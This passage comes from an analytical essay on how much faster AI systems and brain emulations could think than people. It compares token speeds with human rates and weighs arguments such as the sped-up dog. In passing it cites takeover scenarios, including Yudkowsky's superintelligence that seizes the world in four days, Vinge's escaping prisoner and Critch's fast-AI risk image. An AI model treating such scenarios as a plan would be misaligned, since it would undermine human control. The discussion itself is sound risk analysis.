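Customers already pay extra for speed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 cost up to six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed. At the maximum price, the same money could run six standard copies, which would together write about 410 tokens a second, compared with 170 from the fast one.

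Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* predicts that lasting demand for such speed will come from people waiting for an answer, for example in a spoken conversation, and that its use in programming will be temporary. If so, companies will run most of their unattended AI systems in large numbers at moderate speeds, even though much higher speeds are possible.

### How fast people read, speak and type

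Comparing these speeds with human ones is harder, because people do not think in tokens. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measure human behaviour in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries about one bit, so a five-letter word carries about five bits and the typist produces about ten bits a second.

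Other activities give similar results. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded memorizes a cube's arrangement, about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. The winner of a memory contest learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards, about 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. Some of the estimates that Zheng and Meister collect are higher, including 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading, so their overall figure of ten is rough.

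Zheng and Meister also calculate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about ten bits a second, as much as the whole person. A brain contains billions of neurons, so slow components can't by themselves explain why people act so slowly. They ask instead why people can only think about one thing at a time, and regard the question as unsolved. Whatever the cause, a brain emulation would have the same limitation, though at s = 100 it would act at about 1,000 bits a second.

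The bit rate measures a mind's output, not how much thinking produced it. A chess player who chooses among 30 possible moves conveys about five bits. If the choice takes ten minutes, the rate is less than a hundredth of a bit per second. That is about a thousandth of a typist's rate, but it doesn't mean the player is thinking a thousand times more slowly.

*AI 2027* tries to estimate the speed of thought itself. Dean equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that a person thinks at ten words a second, or about 13 tokens. This is five times typing speed. In Zheng and Meister's terms, it would be 50 bits a second, the top of the range they found. Dean gives no measurement to support the figure, but it is a sensible choice for avoiding exaggeration of the machines' advantage. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* calculates that a person thinking at 13 tokens a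 second would need 2.67 eight-hour days to produce a million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode could write them in 22 minutes.

| Activity or model | Tokens per second | Compared with typing | Compared with AI 2027's figure for thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 2.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Speaking at 160 words a minute | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Silent reading at 240 words a minute | 5.3 | 2 | 0.4 |
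| Human thought, according to AI 2027 | 13.3 | 5 | 1 |
| Erdil's estimate for a large model | 50 | 19 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58–79 | 22–30 | 4–6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79–97 | 30–36 | 6–7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (company figure) | up to 750 | 280 | 56 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 620 | 125 |

Fifty tokens a second is about nine times faster than most people read, though Erdil described it as not far from human reading speed. His comparison with typing was more accurate. In reply to a reader, he put the model at about 20 times faster, close to the 19 in the table.

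Ultrafast mode has already passed a speed that Dean forecast for the end of 2027. His summary predicts about a million copies running at 50 times human speed, but his detailed figures for the same period are lower, at 600,000 copies and 430 tokens a second, which is 32 times human speed by his measure. However, he was forecasting the average speed of hundreds of thousands of copies, while OpenAI offers 750 tokens a second only to a small group of customers.

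### Tokens per task

Writing speed measures thinking speed only if the model and the person need about the same number of tokens for the task. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens a second and a person thinks at 10. The model seems to be 100 times faster. If the task takes the person 6,000 tokens, they finish in ten minutes, and a model that also needed 6,000 would finish in six seconds. But if the model needs 60,000 tokens because it checks its work repeatedly and follows more false leads, it takes a minute and is only ten times faster. In general,

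speedup on the task = (model's tokens per second ÷ person's tokens per second) ÷ (model's tokens ÷ person's tokens).

The number of tokens varies widely. Artificial Analysis measures how long each model takes to deliver a 500-token answer, including any reasoning beforehand. At its strongest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 took 649 seconds, or nearly eleven minutes. Writing the answer took only about five of those seconds. At 97 tokens a second, the remaining time corresponds to roughly 62,000 tokens of reasoning. A typist could copy out the finished answer in about three minutes. At its lowest setting, the same model took 11 seconds.

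A model that writes faster can take longer to reach the same quality. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, writes 234 tokens a second in its strongest setting, almost three times as many as Claude Opus 5.5 in its lowest. The two settings score almost the same on the intelligence index, 36 for Haiku and 35 for Opus, but in the timing test Haiku took 329 seconds to answer and Opus took 11. The timing test and the index use different questions, so Haiku may not take 30 times as long on any particular task.

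Erdil used the same trade-off between speed and quality to argue against the broader claim that whenever a machine learns to do a task, it does it much faster than a person. He pointed out that in 1997 the chess program Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it ran on a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers needed far more time than their human opponents to play that well. The first machine to match people at a difficult task may therefore be slow, because its designers have used all the available computing power to make it good enough.

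Future AI systems may well be slow at first, but once a machine has reached human quality, better hardware and more efficient methods can reduce the time it needs. Today's models answer in seconds many questions that would take an expert minutes, so high quality and high speed can go together.

### Whole tasks

An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, may run programs, search the web and open documents as well as write tokens. All of these add to the total time a task takes, and chips that write tokens faster do little to speed up the other activities.

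Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode with the same model at standard speed. Ultrafast can write up to 14 times faster, but it completed professional tasks from the GDPval test only 5.6 times faster. It was 6.9 times faster on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very difficult academic questions on which the model spends most of its time reasoning. Cerebras makes the chips, but it had no reason to exaggerate the gap between writing speed and task speed.

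If Ultrafast wrote 14 times faster throughout, the GDPval result implies that writing took about 88 per cent of the original time. In a 100-minute task, writing would have shrunk from 88 minutes to about six, while the other steps still took 12 minutes. Even a model that wrote its tokens instantly would therefore have been less than nine times faster than the standard version. Part of the gap may also be due to Ultrafast running below its top speed, in which case the other steps took less than 12 per cent of the original time.

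How much faster AI models are than people depends on which parts of the work are timed. When OpenAI introduced its GDPval benchmark in 2025, it estimated that leading models completed the tasks about 100 times faster than professionals, who took around seven hours on average. That implies about four minutes per task for the models. OpenAI counted only the time a model spent producing its answer, and acknowledged that this excluded the time people would need to check and correct it. If a professional spends an hour doing that, the whole job takes about 64 minutes, which is less than seven times faster than a professional working alone.

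METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a well-known measure of AI progress called the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. METR measures this length by how long the tasks take skilled people, not by how long they take the model, though people often mistake the time horizon for a measure of the model's speed. A model with a time horizon of 12 hours might finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes or in two days. If its time horizon doubles, the model can do harder tasks but may not work any faster.

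Large projects add another difficulty, because many copies of a model usually work on them at once. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. The agents ported 535,496 lines in 11 days, using about 50 workflows. A very fast programmer who ported 1,000 lines every working day would need more than two years, nearly 70 times as long. If all 50 workflows had run side by side the whole time, each would have been only about 1.4 times as fast as that programmer, or about 14 times as fast as one who ported a more ordinary 100 lines a day.

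The agents averaged a little over half a line per second. A line of code is about ten tokens, so this is under six tokens a second, roughly a tenth of what a single copy of a leading model can write. The agents must have spent most of their time on other things, such as reading the old code, running tests and fixing mistakes. Faster chips would shorten some of this work, and more agents would help wherever the files could be ported separately. But when an agent has to fix one error before the next becomes visible, extra agents have to wait, and only a faster agent can finish sooner.

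## What a human sped up a few hundred times could do

A machine could think exactly as one competent professional does, but 300 times as fast (s = 300). This speedup is modest by the standards of the speed argument and well within the limits set by distance and heat. The machine would do 300 subjective days of thinking, or about ten months, in each outside day, and three centuries in each outside year.

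A forty-year career of 2,000 hours a year comes to 80,000 working hours. At 300 times human speed, a machine running continuously would finish them in 267 hours, or about 11 days. If it kept human nights, weekends and holidays, the career would take 49 days. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) forecasts a society of brain emulations that work about 12 hours per subjective day. On that schedule, the career would take 22 days.

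To a mind running 300 times faster than a human's, the outside world seems to slow down by the same factor. If a colleague takes 10 seconds to reply, the fast mind waits 50 subjective minutes. A person speaking 160 words a minute produces about one word every two subjective minutes, so the fast mind would do better to work on something else and read a transcript later.

| Outside event | At s = 300 | At s = 10,000 | At s = 1,000,000 |
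|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-second reply | 50 minutes | 28 hours | 116 days |
| A one-hour experiment | 12.5 days | 1.1 years | 114 years |
| An eight-hour night | 100 days | 9 years | 913 years |
| A one-month delivery | almost 25 years | 820 years | 82,000 years |

### Which work gains most

Speed helps most with work that needs only thought and information already at hand. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives theoretical mathematics as the clearest case, and mentions Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of how deep such work can go. Wiles spent about eight years on the proof, including a year repairing a gap. At s = 300, eight years of work would take under ten days. But Wiles repaired the gap with a former student, Richard Taylor, who would have had to run at the same speed.

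Reading would speed up almost as much. A 100,000-word book takes about seven hours to read at 240 words a minute, which is 83 seconds of outside time at s = 300. The fast mind could also plan what to say, spending five minutes of its own time on every sentence in a conversation and still answering after one second of outside time.

Programming gains less, because the computers don't speed up. A one-minute test would last five subjective hours. A 2-gigahertz processor would seem to run at about 7 megahertz, the clock rate of a personal computer from the mid-1980s, though it would do far more in each cycle. Hanson expects fast programmers to give up most serial software and write parallel software instead. He also thinks a very fast individual might spend a subjective lifetime building a single software system.

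Work that depends on instruments, living things or other people would gain the least from faster thinking. According to Yudkowsky, astronomers who thought twice as fast would probably just be more frustrated waiting for telescope time. To a researcher thinking 300 times faster, a one-year clinical trial would seem to last 300 years.

Negotiations take as long as the slower side needs, but the faster side can prepare every reply. In *Fast em bosses*, Hanson argues that the private gain from a faster mind grows with the importance of the negotiation, so he expects organisations to give their leaders the fastest minds.

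### Larger speedups in the literature

Writers on this subject usually choose speedups much larger than 300 times. They can calculate how much subjective time would pass, but they often have to imagine what the mind would do in that time.

Bostrom's emulation, running at s = 10,000, writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. An afternoon gives it enough subjective hours, but a thesis also needs a supervisor, and if the supervisor took a week to read a draft, the emulation would wait 190 subjective years. In the passage that Milan reproduces, the emulation also has time to order a new teacup while the old one is still falling. If the shop delivered the next day, the emulation would wait 27 subjective years for the cup.

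Yudkowsky (2008) considers a human mind sped up a million times, which would live through a subjective year in 31 seconds. He argues that physics permits such a machine, based on the speed of light and the energy that synapses use. His argument supports the possibility of the speedup, but it doesn't show what anyone could achieve with so much time to think.

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky jokes about a superintelligence that takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for custom-ordered proteins. These figures imply a speedup of s = 1.8 million. He admits that the complaint is implausibly human, but the joke illustrates how a process that looks sudden to people could involve a very long series of attempts and delays.

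In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Critch uses a film to convey the danger of fast machines. The film was shot in slow motion from a train entering a station, and the people on the platform hardly move. Critch then asks the viewer to imagine a year in which AI systems make decisions and act 10 million times faster than people. To those systems, the year would last 10 million subjective years, and humans would seem as still as plants.

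The factor of 10 million is the familiar ratio of clock rates to firing rates, which greatly overstates how fast a machine could think. A commenter on the post calculated from the frame rates that the film slows events only about 26 times. At s = 300, people would appear slowed more than eleven times as much as in the film, so Critch's image of nearly motionless humans doesn't depend on the factor of 10 million.

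His assumption that the machines also act faster is more doubtful. Another commenter pointed out that a moving object's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a drone that moved 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times as much energy. A fast mind could control a small body more easily. Hanson expects a brain emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human to suit a body about a millimetre tall.

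Hanson gives the most detailed account of how fast such minds would run in practice. He puts the typical speed at about s = 1,000, give or take a factor of four, which just includes s = 300. He argues that because the brain does so much in parallel, doubling an em's speed mostly means doubling its circuits, so the cost is proportional to speed up to about s = 1,000,000. Above that the cost rises steeply, and he suggests that no amount of money would buy a speedup beyond about a billion.

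The assumption that cost is proportional to speed may be optimistic, because the prices of present AI systems rise faster than their speed. If it holds, a subjective hour costs the same at any speed in that range, and how fast ems run depends on other factors.

Ems who often talk to each other need to run at similar speeds and be close enough that signal delays don't interrupt them. Hanson calculates that ems at s = 1,000 need to be within 15 kilometres of each other. Light covers that distance and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which feels like a tenth of a second to them. By the same calculation, the limit at s = 300 is 50 kilometres. Hanson expects typical speeds to fall as em cities grow.

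A faster em could use its training for more subjective time before its job changed. Hanson thinks the em economy might double every month, changing many jobs as it does so. An em would have to run at s = 1,200 to fit a century-long career into a month, and at s = 300 it would fit in only 25 years. These career lengths follow from arithmetic, but the monthly doubling is a forecast that depends on cheap emulations and on factories that can copy themselves quickly. Hanson attributes the fast growth mainly to those factories and thinks the ems' speed of thought would add little.

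In *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson rejects a far more extreme scenario. Some people had told him that a million top researchers, each running at s = 1,000,000 and each 100 times as productive as the average, could do three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. The arithmetic is correct if this means three centuries of work by 1,000 average researchers. Hanson replies that the million researchers would cost at least as much as a trillion human-speed ems, so the economy would have to grow enormously first. He also notes that research progress, where economists have measured it, grows more like the square root of the number of researchers.

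The cost is the stronger of these two objections. Even if the square root applied to the whole 100-billion-fold increase, a factor of about 316,000 would remain, and the three centuries of research would take a little over eight hours.

### One fast mind or 300 ordinary ones

If none of them rests, one mind running at 300 times human speed does 7,200 hours of thinking a day, and so do 300 equally able minds running at human speed. Both would finish a 3,000-hour project in ten hours if the work could be divided perfectly. But if 1 per cent of the work has to be done in sequence, the 300 minds need 30 hours for that part and about ten for the rest, while the fast mind still finishes the whole project in ten. If half the work is sequential, the 300 minds need about two months.

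Yudkowsky argues that much of science and technology is sequential. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, for example. He also observes that Intel hasn't doubled its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, and infers that its most valuable discoveries have to build on earlier ones. In a footnote he credits Carl Shulman with another explanation, that Intel may be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

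Yudkowsky's other example is a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky writes that the team played far above the level of its best individual members, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions, which weakens the example considerably. Kasparov was also a much better player than his opponents, so the game is poor evidence about minds of equal ability.

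A single fast mind can also have an advantage on closely connected tasks. In *Fast em bosses*, Hanson considers two jobs that need careful coordination. Two workers would have to keep talking to each other, while one fast worker could do both jobs and already know what each required. The fast worker would lose some time switching between them and would probably be less suited to one of the jobs than a specialist.

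A group of 300 researchers does better than one researcher sped up 300 times when a problem needs varied viewpoints. Suppose each researcher has a 1 per cent chance of having the right background and habits of thought to see a solution. Among 300 researchers, the chance that at least one sees it is 95 per cent. The fast researcher gets 300 times as long to think, but their chance may stay close to 1 per cent if more time doesn't supply the background or habits they lack.

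The fast researcher could make up for some of this by studying other subjects. A five-year education would take six days of outside time, so it could qualify in a new field every week. It would know more but have the same temperament, and it would be checking its own work for mistakes it was inclined to make. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland recognise a similar problem with AI researchers. Each copy might match the best human researcher, but the copies together might do worse than a human group because they all thought alike. Greenblatt and Lifland assume for their argument that this problem has been solved.

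### Rest, memory and company

The 11-day figure for a career applies only to a mind that never tires, and an exact copy of a person would still get tired when run on a computer. Hanson suggests running sleep and leisure on faster hardware. If an em worked for 12 subjective hours a day at s = 300 and spent the other 12 at s = 3,000, it would complete its 80,000 working hours in about 12 days, compared with 22 if it also rested at s = 300. He also expects ems to make rested copies of themselves for short tasks and end or retire them afterwards, though the original would not gain anything the copies had learned.

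An emulation has no ageing body, but its mind may still deteriorate. Hanson argues that brains grow inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, so after a few subjective centuries an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones. At 300 times human speed, this would happen after about one year in the outside world.

Yudkowsky, in *Re: Big Bang is Bunk*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, expects a human mind to change profoundly after a couple of millennia and to disintegrate long before a billion years. He also writes that a mind sped up a hundred million times would live through a billion years in about five minutes, but it would actually take ten years. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's limits on a mind's useful life are guesses, because no human mind has lasted much longer than 120 years. An owner could avoid the problem by going back to a younger saved copy of the mind, but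 that copy would have to learn from notes everything that had happened since it was saved.

Storage space is unlikely to be the problem. If a mind retained ten bits a second, about the rate Zheng and Meister found for human activity, three centuries would add only 12 gigabytes. But nobody knows whether the brain's way of storing memories could keep that many in order. A faithful emulation would also forget as people do, so it would need excellent records of its own work.

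Isolation is a more immediate danger. The United Nations' Mandela Rules prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row. At s = 300, a mind would experience 15 days in 72 minutes, so it could exceed that limit during its human colleagues' long lunch break, and it would be alone for months when they went home for the night.

Its operators could pause it whenever they left, or slow it to human speed for conversations. This would spare it the loneliness but lose the extra thinking time. They could instead give it colleagues who run at the same speed. A group of twelve would have company and more varied ideas, and would need only 72 kilowatts at the brain's efficiency, but it would no longer be a single fast mind.

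### A century of science

At s = 300, a person would experience a century in four months of outside time. A scientist who worked through that whole century without rest would complete 438 working years of 2,000 hours each. The world's full-time researchers, who number about nine million, together do that much work in 26 minutes.

Even a scientist sped up 300 times would struggle to keep up with new papers. Researchers publish about three million a year. If the scientist spent one subjective hour on each paper and never stopped, they could read 2.6 million a year, with no time left for their own research.

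Counting hours underestimates the fast scientist if most of the nine million researchers add little to progress. Yudkowsky believes science depends far more on time than on the number of scientists. His evidence is that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He admits he knows most fields only from a distance. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of significant advances and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about the same factor by which the number of scientists grew.

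How much this decline would affect a lone fast scientist depends on its cause. If science wastes effort because researchers can't follow or build on each other's work, a lone fast scientist would avoid much of the waste. But the remaining discoveries may be harder, and a fast scientist would face those harder experiments too. In the same discussion, a physicist who studied graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the first experiments had been fairly simple and each later one was much more complicated.

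If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the scientist's century would match 26 minutes of world science at its present size. Under Hanson's square-root rule, nine million researchers make only 3,000 times as much progress as one, so the century would match 53 days. If the number of researchers made no difference, it would match 438 years. That last figure is absurd, because one person would have to master every field and carry out every experiment. The square-root rule is uncertain because economists measured it on groups, not on individuals working alone.

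The fast scientist would do best in mathematics and theory. Einstein took about eight years to develop general relativity. Someone who had the same ideas would take about ten days at s = 300. Nobody could have discovered penicillin or the structure of DNA by thought alone, because those discoveries depended on observations. After a century of thought, the scientist would have only four more months of the world's observations.

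Speeding up the whole scientific community would have a very different effect. It would still have nine million researchers, with all their specialities and disagreements, so the rule for adding more researchers would no longer matter. Work that depends only on thought would advance 300 times faster, so a century of it would take four months. Yudkowsky considers this the better model of a fast AI, and writes that we should picture a whole civilisation in a locked box with a slow internet connection rather than a single blind spirit. The civilisation would still have to wait for experiments, but it could divide up the available data and look for quicker ways to get more.

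Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the effect on AI research by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. SlowCorp has 800 researchers of average quality and one week. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and a year. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 of the best researchers and 50 years, to represent AI systems that work 50 times faster than people. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in that speed, so the systems think at most 17 times faster.

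They expect that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp did. A similar improvement should therefore make AutomatedCorp at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. This is much less than the increase in effective labour, which is 160-fold. That figure combines the 50-fold speed with a gain of only about three times from having 50 times as many researchers, because they assume some effort is duplicated.

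They also consider the objection that extra labour might add little at a company that already has enough of it for its computers, just as a farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its harvest but one with a hundred times as much would gain very little. They reply that AI research kept making progress while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years, so there is no reason to think that today's balance of researchers and computers is special. This is a reasonable argument against a sharp limit, but the evidence comes from a period when computers became much more powerful and researchers thought no faster.

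## Whether faster thinking gives new insight

A scientist who thought 300 times faster than other people would do a century of work in four months. Critics of premise 4, the claim that much faster thinking is a large gain in capability, doubt that the extra work would lead to ideas that were beyond the scientist to begin with. They usually illustrate this with the example of a dog whose thinking is sped up.

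### The fast dog

In 1993, Vinge used the example of a dog to explain why he doubted that speed alone could produce strong superhumanity. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and wondered whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At s = 1,000,000, the speed of the prisoner in his locked house, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours. Vinge clearly expected no insight, but he added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

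Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, uses the dog example against a different claim, that machine intelligence will improve itself in an exponential runaway. Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts this will ever happen. Some people who expect it cite the speed advantage of silicon over brains, and he answers that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. He accepts that faster chips have helped AI systems learn from more data, but writes that human intelligence also takes years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." Walsh kept the passage almost unchanged in a later version for *AI Magazine*. In both versions he expects AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, so he disputes one way of reaching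 superhuman intelligence, not that AI will reach it.

Written out in full, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some problems need concepts or abilities that a particular mind lacks.
2. Running that mind faster gives it more steps of the kind it already takes, and no other kind.
3. More steps of that kind never produce the missing concepts or abilities.
4. Therefore no speedup, however large, lets the mind solve those problems.

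The first premise is obviously true of dogs. The second is true by definition, because s compares minds at equal quality of thought. The third is harder to judge, because minds can sometimes develop concepts they don't yet have. A child who has never heard of negative numbers can learn about them, and someone must have first thought of them without being taught. So the third premise may be true for dogs and chess but false for people and most of mathematics.

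### Could a dog learn chess?

Yampolskiy (2017), a computer scientist, replied to Walsh point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He had earlier published much the same list of objections to runaway machine intelligence, but he thinks Walsh's dog argument is weaker than it looks.

He points out that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so a faster mind would score higher. At s = 300, a 45-minute test would last 225 subjective hours, enough for someone to reach every question and check every answer. But they would still miss any question they couldn't solve at any speed, and a sped-up dog would still score nothing. The reply shows that speed is part of what the tests measure, but not that it supplies a missing ability.

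He also claims, more boldly, that a dog might learn to play a decent game of chess after thousands of years of training. He writes that people have taught animals some sign language and simple arithmetic, and that teachers have found ways to train people with severe learning disabilities whom others had given up on, often by taking much longer. A dog's brain, like ours, is a network of neurons.

However, Vinge's dog simply lives for a thousand years, while Yampolskiy's is trained by a teacher who knows chess, chooses the exercises and rewards the right moves. Much of the insight would come from the teacher, who would also have to think as fast as the sped-up dog. If the dog did learn, that would show that its brain could hold the skill, but not that it could have discovered the skill alone.

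Yampolskiy anticipates the objection that language and some other abilities depend on brain structures a dog hardly has, so the dog would need millions of years of evolution rather than thousands of years of training. He answers with reports of people who function almost normally with most of their brain missing, and of patients who recover from serious brain damage, which suggest to him that brain tissue is very adaptable. The best-known case is a French civil servant whose skull contained mostly fluid. He had a job, a family and a tested IQ of 75. But his brain had grown under human genes and he had a human upbringing, so his case is good evidence that a human brain can survive drastic distortion, but not that a dog's brain could do a human brain's work.

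Yampolskiy also compares the dog with the Intel 286, a 1982 processor that was too slow to recognise speech as someone talked, though a faster one could. The comparison leaves out the software. A faster 286 still needs someone to write the speech recognition program, and speeding up a dog doesn't give it a program for chess. The comparison better illustrates a time limit, since the slow processor could have recognised the same words hours later if it had enough memory.

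His last point is that the argument is speculation until somebody simulates a dog accurately and runs it fast, which nobody has done. This is fair, and ordinary dogs provide only weak evidence. There are several hundred million of them, so together they live more than a million dog-years every day, and they have discovered nothing that looks like human insight. But each dog lives for little more than a decade and passes on very little to the next, so many short lives may not predict what would happen in one very long one.

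### People already have general abilities

A defender of the speed argument can fully accept the point about the dog, because premise 2 starts with a mind of human quality. Such a mind can already do mathematics, write programs, make plans and persuade people. A speed superintelligence only has to do these things much faster. Vinge's prisoner, for example, needs only thoughts that a clever person could have.

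History is also evidence against applying the objection's third premise to people. Human brains have probably changed little in the past 50,000 years, but in that time people have invented written numbers, calculus and quantum theory. New concepts came from more thinking of the same kind, along with new observations, writing, and many people who could build on each other's work. A single fast mind would have the extra thinking and could keep notes, but it would not automatically have new observations or many others to work with.

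Yampolskiy mentions a more theoretical reason to treat human intelligence as special. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a person who follows rules with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time can compute anything that any computer can. So in at least one sense, enough time would let a person do everything a machine could, but more time wouldn't help a dog, because it can't follow the rules.

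The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, goes further in a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* that readers debate in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He claims that people can explain anything that can be explained. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if the brain's limits are only in speed and memory, people can overcome them with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If Rees means something else, Deutsch thinks he is saying that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

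In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch applies the same reasoning to specialized brain regions. Suppose some people lack a region that produces mathematical insight. Because that region would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, a device that computed and produced the same signals and chemical changes could replace it. Deutsch concludes that all hardware limits come down to speed and memory. He adds that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed themselves up. That may eventually close the gap, but whoever had faster thinking first would be ahead until then.

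If Deutsch is right, a human mind could eventually solve any problem that another mind could, so the example of the sped-up dog would not apply to people. A quality superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, would differ from us only in speed, memory and what it had learned so far.

Deutsch nevertheless agrees with Vinge that an animal such as a dog needs rewiring before speed will help. He says a dog caught in a bush shakes until it gets free, because it has no program for making its position temporarily worse to escape. Such a program need not be complicated, and evolution could have provided it, but shaking faster is no substitute for it. He also thinks an ape's brain could run a human intellect, but only after someone made intricate changes to its neurons.

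### Is computing the same as understanding?

Readers of Deutsch's passage object that working something out is not the same as understanding it. One writes that at kindergarten age he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false that computers rely on, without knowing why he was doing it. If he had forgotten a rule, he could not have figured it out again. Similarly, a patient person who carried out a chess program's instructions by hand would play exactly as well as the program but might learn nothing about chess.

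This objection defeats the simple argument from the Church-Turing thesis, but Deutsch doesn't rely on that alone. He separates the hardware, which he considers universal, from the software, which has to be able to create explanations. The weak part of his case is the claim that human software can reach every explanation. A world without anything supernatural could still contain explanations too large or too strange for a person to find. Deutsch reasonably asks anyone who thinks something is impossible to explain why, but the lack of such an explanation does not prove that people can understand everything. One reader points out that nobody can give an example of a thought that people can't have.

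Memory is a separate difficulty because Deutsch's argument allows people as much as they need, while s measures only speed. A machine with ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible states. If it follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, it must start repeating itself after at most 1,024 steps, however fast it runs. A brain has too many possible states for this limit to matter in practice, but people can keep only a few things in mind at once, which affects their thinking every day.

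The original proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra, takes up roughly 10,000 journal pages by about a hundred mathematicians. At one page an hour, a mathematician thinking 300 times faster than normal (s = 300) could read it in about 33 hours of outside time. They might notice connections that nobody else has had time to look for. But they could hold no more of the proof in mind at once than anyone else, so they might never have an idea that required keeping a thousand pages in mind together.

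Notes help a thinker only up to a point. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay about the limits of intelligent machines, imagines an ant with billions of years and whole galaxies of notebooks. The ant could perhaps come to understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant, and it is unclear who would teach the ant to use them. People use notes far better than an ant could, so the comparison exaggerates the difficulty for people. Still, it shows why knowing that something is possible in principle can tell us very little about what any actual mind will do.

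Patel asks why, if people are universal explainers, so many adults struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replies that anyone without a brain defect could learn even quantum computing, but that many people lack the background knowledge or don't want to learn it enough. He mentions a colleague who would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to learn it. Patel finds this hard to reconcile with evidence that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores. Even on Deutsch's account, the extra time from a speedup is useful only to a mind that wants to spend it on learning, and the speedup doesn't provide that motivation.

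### Speeding up the thinker, the world or both

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, asks how speed affects the quality of decisions. He separates a thinker from its environment and considers what happens when either one runs faster.

Suppose a doctor watches a monitor that shows a new reading every minute. If the doctor, the monitor and the patient all run 300 times faster, the doctor still gets one reading per subjective minute and makes the same decisions as before. Hutter observes that the inhabitants of a simulated world could not tell if someone sped up their whole world, unless they could see outside it. If they could, people outside would look slower to them, but no less clever.

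If only the patient and the monitor speed up, the doctor gets five readings a second. This is the same as slowing the doctor down. The doctor can draw on more information when making decisions but has less time to think about each reading, and beyond some rate can't use the extra readings.

The speed argument concerns the remaining case, where only the doctor speeds up. At s = 300, the doctor has five subjective hours to think about each reading. Hutter expects decisions to be better reasoned but less well informed, because the doctor learns less for every hour of thought. He considers such reflection a key part of intelligence, so he thinks the extra speed should improve decisions. But he suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from a fixed amount of information. If the readings fit two diseases equally well, the doctor may not be able to work out which one the patient has,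 even after five hours of thought.

The benefit also depends on how the thinker uses the time. Many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which can give an answer whenever someone interrupts them and give better ones the longer they run. According to Hutter, they can reach the best possible answer on some simple, well-defined search and planning problems if they have unlimited computing power. On more realistic problems, especially those that involve learning, they usually stop improving before reaching the best answer, so a faster mind of this kind would make the same mistakes sooner.

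Hutter then asks whether a program is more intelligent than a slower one that always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. He helped to develop a formal theory that defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the mathematical version, nothing else happens until the program acts, so both programs get the same score. Few real environments work this way, so speed can affect whether a program achieves its goals. In timed chess, for example, a player who runs out of time before finding the perfect move loses.

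In noughts and crosses, a player who knows the perfect strategy can't improve on it by thinking longer, so two perfect players can differ only in how quickly they move. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no one has the computing power to find it, so extra thinking time still helps. Hutter doubts that people are close to the best possible performance in the real world, although he says he can't rule it out. He also doubts that speed explains the differences between species, because people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

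### What a deadline changes

Much of the disagreement disappears once somebody says how long the mind has. Let T be the time that a mind would need to solve a problem at ordinary human speed, and let D be the outside time before the answer is due. If the mind keeps working without a break, it finishes in time when

T ≤ s × D.

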